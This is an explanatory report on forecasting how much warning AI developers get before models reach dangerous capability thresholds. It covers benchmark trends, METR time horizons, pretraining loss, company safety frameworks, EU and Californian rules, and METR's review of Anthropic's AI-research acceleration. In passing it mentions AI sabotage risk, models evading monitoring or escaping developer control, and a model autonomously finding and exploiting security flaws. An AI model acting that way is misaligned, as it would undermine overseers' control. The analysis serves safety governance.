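The researchers used four measures. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon. They built the third from several mathematics tests and the fourth from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

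They fitted eight curves to each measure:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models
- a line that may bend once
- five curves that keep getting steeper, the most extreme of which reaches infinity at a finite date

They fitted every curve to the early data and compared its predictions with what came later. Then they added one more observation, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the data. Their main measure was the prediction error over the next six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies can seem to progress faster just by releasing models more often, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

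On every measure except WeirdML, progress had clearly sped up since 2023, and the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, possibly because companies haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, or because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

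The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that AI progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. A developer worried about AI help with laboratory work should therefore be cautious about using a doubling time measured on software tasks.

The success of the two lines suggests a lasting change of speed but doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, though, and they give different lead times, especially for distant thresholds. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a work month in 12 months and a work year in 21. If every doubling takes four months, it reaches them in 13.5 and 28 months. The choice of curve makes little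 difference for a threshold just above current models, but a developer planning security several years ahead has to account for it.

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A threshold 10 points above the best current model would be 15 months away at the earlier rate and 8 months away at the later one.

A single company's trend can also mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* discusses Mythos Preview, which appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. Outsiders who converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale found the model roughly on trend. A reader pointed out that both results used the same underlying data. The conversion compared Mythos Preview with every company's models, and Anthropic had been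 behind its rivals, so some of its apparent acceleration may have been catching up. A company that promises safeguards for its own models still needs its own trend, but a regulator asking when any company will reach a threshold needs the trend in the best score.

### When the tests run out

A test can't show how far a model's abilities extend beyond the test's hardest questions. Todd notes that the longest task in METR's suite takes about 30 hours. He estimated from AECI that Mythos Preview would have a 50 percent horizon of around 40 hours, which the suite could not confirm. METR published the result with a warning: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite".

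If the true figure was 40 hours, a work month was only 2.1 doublings away. At four months per doubling, it was about 8 months away, not 13.5. This error grows as models improve, so the estimate becomes less reliable when the developer needs it most. The inverse-rate method for landslides instead becomes more reliable as collapse nears.

Predicting one measure from another does not reliably solve the problem. Todd also expected an 80 percent horizon of around 6 hours, well within the range METR can measure, but METR found 3.1 hours. The prediction was almost one doubling too high, or about four months of progress.

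ECI scores are also uncertain for the leading models. In one set of Epoch AI's scores, the top model was Gemini 3 Pro, at 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. At Epoch AI's estimated pace of 14 points a year since September 2024, the upper end is nearly four months of progress above the central figure. That uncertainty alone could set off a trigger that fires when the estimated date moves three months earlier. Corrections can also move the date. In March 2026, METR fixed a calculation error that had affected its published horizons.

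METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), their update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

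Companies' own data suggest that the gap between tests and ordinary work is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam also found that the gap was widening. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

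A developer whose threshold is the automation of AI research may therefore have more time than the benchmark trend suggests. This is less true of a threshold for hacking. Attackers usually know whether a break-in has worked, so hacking is much more like the tasks on which AI has improved fastest.

### Does capability have a unit?

All these calculations use scores or hours as if they measured capability in equal steps. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has such a scale. Going from 1°C to 2°C is the same increase in temperature as going from 2°C to 3°C. But scores on a maths test only suggest who is better at maths, not by how much, so a student who gets 6 out of 10 is not 50 percent better than one who gets 4.

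Lewis applies this to the two most popular charts of AI progress. The ECI rises in a fairly straight line and METR's time horizon curves sharply upward, but he considers them essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. If hours measured capability in equal steps, going from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined, because it more than doubled the horizon.

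The steps in the ECI come from an assumption about how capability turns into scores. If C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, the formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

If α is 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27 percent, a model level with it scores 50 percent, and a model two units above it scores 88 percent. Going from 27 to 50 percent therefore counts as one unit of progress, and going from 50 to 88 percent as two. Lewis points out that other curves fit the data just as well and would give steps of different sizes.

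He thinks this problem is fairly minor, because using a different curve would change the gaps between individual models but leave the broad picture much the same. He is more worried that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If newer benchmarks spread models out differently from older ones, the trend could bend even though AI was improving at the same rate. The formula can correct for this only if the same curve shape suits every benchmark, which he doubts. The speed-up that both the ECI and METR's horizon showed in 2024 might therefore come from a shared flaw in measurement, in which case the two would not confirm each other.

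The best reply is that estimating a lead time doesn't require a scale with equal steps, only one that puts models in the right order and has the threshold marked on it. On a scale that counts doublings from one hour, 16 hours becomes 4 and 167 hours becomes 7.4. An exponential curve in hours and a straight line in doublings are the same forecast, so they reach the threshold on the same day. When the estimated date moves, it moves by the same amount on both scales, so excess shortening doesn't depend on the unit either.

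The unit does affect how people extend the trend. Suppose the horizon has just risen from 8 hours to 16 in four months. Someone who expects it to keep rising by two hours a month will predict that it reaches 167 hours in about six years, while someone who assumes the horizon will keep doubling every four months will predict 13.5 months. Past data can help people choose between these methods. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted far better than a straight line in hours, and Epoch AI's test on unseen data is a stricter version of the same check. Lewis's objection still applies beyond the hardest existing tests, where nobody can check which scale works.

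The choice of scale also matters for any threshold stated as a speed. If the doubling time stays at four months, progress measured in doublings never speeds up, but progress measured in hours per month becomes twice as fast every four months. A company that promised to act when progress was "twice as fast" would act within four months if it measured in hours, but would never act if it measured in doublings. Anyone using such a threshold has to name the scale in advance. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, for example, refers to AECI scores, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

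### Pretraining loss as a shared yardstick

Pretraining loss is a measure that does not depend on test questions. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

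In November 2026, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare their progress and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures even though they would help its competitors. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures the loss on its internal source code.

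overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

That range can serve as a threshold. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

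The evidence for the faster speed covers less than a year of releases. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

He also observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures accelerated during those years. A developer that estimated lead time from loss alone would have seen very little progress.

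This is the main point of the reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's loss curve in return and calls loss "an excellent research tool", but says it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the comparisons.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
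| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 is more damaging to the proposal because it had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models yet scored below o1 and o3. The reply to Lewis requires a scale that at least puts models in the right order, and loss doesn't do that for finished models.

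Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit. According to oaoage, he warns that developers could change the measured loss by altering how they train a model or format the test, and that a limit might push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves.

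Pachocki had already named comparison between companies and progress outside pretraining among the difficulties, and wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add an extreme example of gaming, in which a model that gave no probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They still favour the proposal as one part of a wider scheme, and think a competent outside group could fairly easily make a shared dataset for all companies.

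The two chief scientists disagree less than this suggests, since Kaplan also wants to track several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Loss can still be a useful addition, because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and, as Kaplan says, use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If loss fell suddenly, the developer would have reason to re-estimate the lead time straight away, without waiting for the finished model's benchmark scores. Steady loss wouldn't justify a longer estimate, though, because o3 improved so much on GPT-4o without any real change in loss.

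## What do AI companies' frameworks and AI laws say about lead time?

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set a sixfold buffer in effective compute between early-warning tests and capability thresholds. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, the buffer lasts 12 × ln 6 / ln g months, which is under 5 months for hundredfold growth.

The company can lose some of that time between tests, because a model might cross the early-warning level the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. The 2023 policy set a three-month interval between tests. According to Anthropic (2026), the company extended it to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The table shows the least warning a sixfold buffer could give if a company tested only at fixed intervals.

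| Yearly growth in effective compute | Length of the buffer | Least warning, tests every 3 months | Least warning, tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 15.5 months | 12.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 10-fold | 9.3 months | 6.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 100-fold | 4.7 months | 1.7 months | none |

A company can protect the buffer by testing whenever effective compute has grown by a set amount. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes light tests at every doubling. If effective compute grows hundredfold a year, it doubles every 1.8 months, so even a model that entered the buffer just after one test would have 2.9 months of it left at the next.

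All these figures assume that the early-warning test is a factor of six below the threshold. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that, for one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish this. It said its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future. The sixfold buffer was therefore partly a goal, and nobody could say how many months of warning it gave.

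### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind also uses early-warning evaluations and sets an "alert threshold" below each of its main capability thresholds. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an alert should come when a model might reach the capability threshold before the company's next full assessment.

The alert is therefore meant to give one testing interval of warning, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how many months that is. The company carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and again if a later version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the case that the model is safe, so the interval depends on when new models and versions are ready. If the next assessment is four months away, an alert that comes four months before the threshold is early enough by the company's definition. But a safeguard that takes 12 months to build,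 starting from the alert, would be eight months late.

After an alert, the company has to assess how close the model is to the threshold, analyse the risk, and draw up a response plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards, but a plan may also change the alert threshold if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the threshold. That makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, though a company in a hurry could use the same clause to dismiss a real warning.

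Google DeepMind also says that it may choose safeguards only once a model reaches a threshold, because it can't always anticipate which ones will be appropriate. This works for misuse filters but could be a serious problem for security. One of its thresholds is an AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. It recommends security level 4 for this threshold, one step below the top level that Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard describes. If the company waited until a model reached the threshold to decide what security to build, it would have the dangerous model well before the security was ready.

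Google DeepMind (2025) says its standard approach includes applying safeguards before models reach its thresholds. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds called tracked capability levels. A model reaches the one for biological and similar weapons if it could lead to attacks that cause significant but not severe harm, and it then gets proportionate safeguards.

The company may also test more often or move its alerts if faster progress makes the buffer too small. This is a weak trigger on excess shortening, since it leads only to more testing and the company decides whether to do it. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside reviewer welcomes the lower thresholds but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited external accountability.

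### How much warning do tests give?

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, use a simple model to show how warnings depend on the quality of tests. In the model, an AI's true level of danger rises by one unit per time step, from 0 to 10. Evaluators see only the highest level their tests have detected, which is never above the true one.

Let k be the sensitivity of the tests, meaning the rate at which they detect danger as the true level rises. If k is constant, the chance that evaluators have noticed by the time an AI is x units past a threshold is

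1 − e^(−kx).

They have a 63 percent chance of noticing within half a step if k is 2, and a 22 percent chance if k is 0.5. Bova and colleagues put the threshold at level 5 and compare several arrangements. The values of k in the table reproduce their results.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Average delay, if evaluators notice | Chance of never noticing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | 0.5 steps | almost zero |
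| 0.5 at every level | 1.5 steps | just under 10% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | just under 0.5 steps | about 10% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 1.27 steps | 40% |

The average delay is shorter in the last row than in the second, even though the tests are worse, because the average excludes cases in which evaluators never notice. In the last two arrangements, tests are poor above level 6. If the threshold lies there, the chance that evaluators never notice exceeds 80 percent.

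Suppose that one step takes six months and the threshold is an early-warning level set below the real danger. If k stays at 2, evaluators notice three months late on average, and if it stays at 0.5, they notice nine months late. Nine months is almost all of Anthropic's sixfold buffer at tenfold growth. A developer could compensate by lowering the early-warning level. If it is two steps below the real danger, evaluators have a 98 percent chance of noticing in time with a k of 2 and a 63 percent chance with a k of 0.5.

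Accurate tests can still detect a danger late if companies run them infrequently. If a company tests one model at level 4 and the next at level 7, even perfect tests reveal the crossing of level 5 two levels late. Bova and colleagues expect competition to reduce both the frequency and the quality of tests, because companies cut the time for testing and evaluators have less time to build tests for the next generation. Evaluators who start late must also do more work in less time, with less data on how fast the danger has been growing.

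They recommend splitting the budget between tests close to current abilities and tests near the threshold. A developer that tests only for the threshold learns nothing about the trend toward it, and so has little basis for estimating lead time.

The figures are illustrations. The model puts all danger on one scale and assumes tests give no false alarms. Bova and colleagues also found it hard to work out k for real tests, including those of METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models. But the model shows that a company has to know how sensitive its tests are before it can say how much warning they give.

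### OpenAI's leading and lagging indicators

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold, and also during development for one that reaches a "Critical" threshold. For AI self-improvement, either of two indicators meets the Critical threshold. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist, and the lagging indicator is AI causing a fivefold speedup in progress from one generation of models to the next, sustained for several months.

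The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, which also proposes the two-month limit on METR's time horizon, argues that both indicators come too late. If "several months" means six, the company would make progress that used to take 30 months before the lagging indicator applied (the post says roughly three years). Progress is also unlikely to jump to five times its old speed suddenly. If it accelerated steadily over the previous six months, that period would add another 18 months' worth, for a total of four years of progress in one year, and a dangerous capability that had seemed three years away at the old pace would already have arrived.

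The criticism of the leading indicator is also fair. The indicator is an AI's ability to do research better than the best humans. That ability should appear before the speed-up it causes, but it is itself dangerous, and the indicator gives no warning before it appears.

The post adds that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or said how it would recognise a superhuman researcher. No outside group evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for self-improvement, although outside groups did evaluate its biological and hacking abilities. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards. It would have to say so publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

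OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered these points directly, but it may change the indicators. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the whole framework.

The nearest thing to a reply is OpenAI's own estimate of its progress. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, by the company's estimate, its AI agents do three days' work for every one that its human researchers do. This measures how much work the agents do, not how fast models improve, so it does not show that progress is close to five times as fast. If researchers mostly wait for computing power or for experiments to finish, extra work by agents speeds up progress much less. The company's chief scientist nevertheless said he hoped for a slowdown.

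Other companies also rely mainly on what their models can already do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and finds that most set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and test whether models have reached them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores frameworks against the level of assurance that other high-risk industries provide. The median score was 18 percent, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

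### Acting before a threshold is confirmed

Companies can gain some time by acting when they can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, says, for example, that the company has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

In 2026, after tests and expert assessments of Astra, a model in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities. It gathered more evidence and confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring increased its use of computing power by about 20 percent.

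On 25 July, Fortune (2026) quoted safety experts who argued that OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level, because they had carried out a real hack during a cybersecurity test. If the experts were right, OpenAI took more than five weeks to confirm that any model had reached that level.

Anthropic also found it difficult to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it wrote one for Opus 4.6. A written report is a safeguard that can be put in place quickly, so the company could promise one without waiting for a clear answer.

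Under this approach, a company acts when it can't rule out danger, so it will act earlier if its tests are poor, provided it admits that they are poor. In Bova and colleagues' model, insensitive tests instead delay action, because evaluators assume an AI system is safe when the tests detect nothing. However, the trigger depends on an AI model that exists or is well into development. It might bring a misuse filter forward by some weeks, but a company that needs two years to build secure facilities has to start long before the model reaches that stage.

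### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the closest thing in law to a lead-time requirement. The code is voluntary, and a company can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The chairs who led drafting of the safety chapter expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies.

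The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires companies that sign it to divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that their models have not reached. Under Measure 1.1, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made with other companies. They must also justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

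If a company reports its lead-time estimate only as "between one and three years," the regulator can't tell whether one year is the 25th percentile or the 1st. A full distribution would give the regulator every percentile, including the early ones that a cautious trigger would use.

Companies must also use their best efforts to gather information for these estimates after releasing a model. They must review their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks are no longer adequate. Twelve months is a long time between reviews of a lead time, since an estimate of 18 months at one review shrinks to 6 by the next if the forecast date stays the same.

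The estimates may also stay private. Signatories give the EU's AI Office unredacted copies of their frameworks, but the public may see less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the code, contains no estimate of when the company will reach the next tier, so outsiders can't score OpenAI's forecasts or see whether its dates have moved. The AI Office can do both if it has the estimates, but the chairs warned that it lacked the capacity to follow trends at the frontier, and they wanted it to set up a foresight unit.

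Measure 4.2 contains the trigger. It applies if the risk from a model is unacceptable, or if the company can reasonably foresee that it soon will be. Before going ahead, the company must make sure that the risk is acceptable and will stay so. It can add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. Unlike a trigger based on observed capability, the measure also covers risks the company can foresee, but it doesn't define "soon" or mention the date estimates from Measure 1.1.

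Companies have to look slightly further ahead on security. When they decide which attackers to defend against, they must consider their models' expected capabilities as well as the current ones. One version of METR's template goes further by requiring a company to protect its model weights against most malicious attackers before it develops a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself. A company can follow that rule only if it predicts, before training a model, what the model will be able to do. METR does not present the template as its own recommendation, but the template shows how a commitment can require a forecast without giving a date.

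### California and Anthropic's draft bill

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but not to estimate when their models will reach the next threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a response to a dilemma in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better policies later, and has inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois.

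Estimated dates would be useful evidence of this kind. If every large developer published one each year, legislators could see how much time the companies thought they had and how accurate their earlier estimates were. Singer and colleagues also say that California will have to respond to the possibility of AI automating AI research, which could quickly shrink the time to prepare.

The draft federal bill that Anthropic presented to US lawmakers sets a very different standard. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relays Politico's October reporting, the government could seek to block a model only if a catastrophe was both foreseeable and imminent, meaning damage above $1 billion, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators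 would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

OpenAI's framework uses nearly the same harm thresholds, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, but covers "foreseeable and material" risks. Unlike an imminent risk, a material risk can be years away. Under Anthropic's draft, a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe in two years might not justify blocking a model, even though the safeguards could take the full two years.

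A short lead time is easier to defend for suspending a model, the action that the draft covers. A company can suspend a model quickly once a judge orders it to, so the response time is mostly the 72 hours plus however long the department and the court need. The basic rule therefore allows the government to wait longer before seeking a suspension than before starting a safeguard that takes years to build. The draft's weakness is that the 72 hours begin only when one of the evaluators' periodic assessments ends. If an assessment took six weeks and the evaluators noticed a danger in the first week, the department might not hear about it until more than five weeks later.

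### Which provisions tie an action to a date?

Only the EU code requires an estimated date, and none of these frameworks or laws requires a safeguard because that date is too close.

| Provision | Does it require a date estimate? | What the company or government has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's alert threshold | no, only a judgement about the period before the next assessment | analyse the risk and draw up a response plan |
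| OpenAI's Critical threshold | no | have safeguards in place during development |
| EU code, Measure 1.1 | yes, as a range or distribution if the company prefers | justify the estimate |
| EU code, Measure 4.2 | no, but it covers risks that will "soon" be unacceptable | make the risk acceptable before going ahead |
| SB 53 | no | publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill | no, but the risk must be "imminent" | report the risk, after which the government may seek a court order |

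The EU could create a lead-time trigger by connecting two existing measures. Signatories must describe the safeguards they would need at each tier and estimate when they will reach the next tier, but they don't have to say how long those safeguards take to build. If they did, the AI Office could interpret "soon" in Measure 4.2 as "before the safeguards can be ready".

Suppose a company expects to reach the next tier in 8 to 20 months and needs 12 months to prepare. Under that interpretation, it would have to begin now, because it might reach the tier before it finished preparing. The present wording would let it argue that a risk at least eight months away isn't coming soon.

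## What happened when Anthropic tied a threshold to the speed of progress?

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met a capability threshold defined by how fast its AI was improving. A threshold on speed is similar to a lead-time trigger, though not identical. A dangerous ability that is 30 months away at the old pace is 15 months away at twice that pace, so forecasters who had assumed the old pace would have to make their predicted date 15 months earlier.

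### How the definition changed

In March 2025, Anthropic set one threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research and another for AI that could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. If a model crossed the first, the company had to write a case identifying the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining what it had done about them.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, described the threshold as AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or only doubling researchers' productivity. On 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of capability progress, which is much harder to double.

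The current version, 3.4, dates from 8 July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capability progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

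The industry's pace on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in 2024, before AI was doing much research, so a threshold that compared progress with the years before 2024 would be too easy to cross. The July wording avoids this by using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline.

METR describes the threshold as an early warning. Crossing it does not mean that a catastrophe is likely, and the policy's main response is written analysis. Version 3.0 introduced regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. In late April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, request outside reviews of the risk reports. In its public summaries of versions 3.0 to 3.3, Anthropic attaches no particular safeguard to a doubling of speed. It says it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

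### One strong model, then an ordinary one

Anthropic measures the speed of AI progress with AECI, its internal version of Epoch AI's index. It plots the scores of its best models by date, fits one straight line up to a chosen model and another from that model onwards, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means progress is twice as fast as before.

The choice of model can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it published ratios for several break points, including these two.

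| Model at which the line bends | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The second ratio is so high because Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only two months earlier. The later line therefore depends almost entirely on one new model. A gain of 8 points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year. If the company had needed two more months to finish the same model, the rate would have been 24 points a year.

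Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7. In its system card (the document that reports the model's test results), Anthropic compared both models with the trend up to Opus 4.6, which rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was 1 point above the trend, which is less than a month ahead and within the margin of error.

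The most likely explanation is that Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of model, and the next Opus model, Opus 4.7, didn't get the gain from the extra size. Opus 4.7 also came too soon to benefit much from Mythos Preview's help with research. But it didn't lower the measured acceleration, because only models that set a new record count toward the slopes, and it scored below Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the jump in April to the work of its human researchers, so even a confirmed doubling would not have met the condition about AI's role.

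### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its production systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

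Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company's best task-based tests had become too easy. A model that passes every test may be barely good enough to pass or far better, so Anthropic had to rely more on estimates of the speed of progress.

The public and private versions of the report gave different impressions of that speed, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR was allowed to read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

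METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is 1.5 percent below the threshold, far too small a difference to measure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but readers of the first would have known that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold.

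In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR had been similarly dissatisfied with the first risk report, from February. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR recommended larger surveys and more leading indicators. By August, Anthropic had at least one such indicator, but the public didn't see how close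 its value was to two.

### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff investigated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time workers and fifteen interviews. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, and data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's AI for the work.

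METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the finding covered only well-specified tasks, on which AI has improved most.

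The benchmark part of the case comes from AECI.

| Estimate of the current speed compared with the earlier speed | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Results under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Main analysis with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
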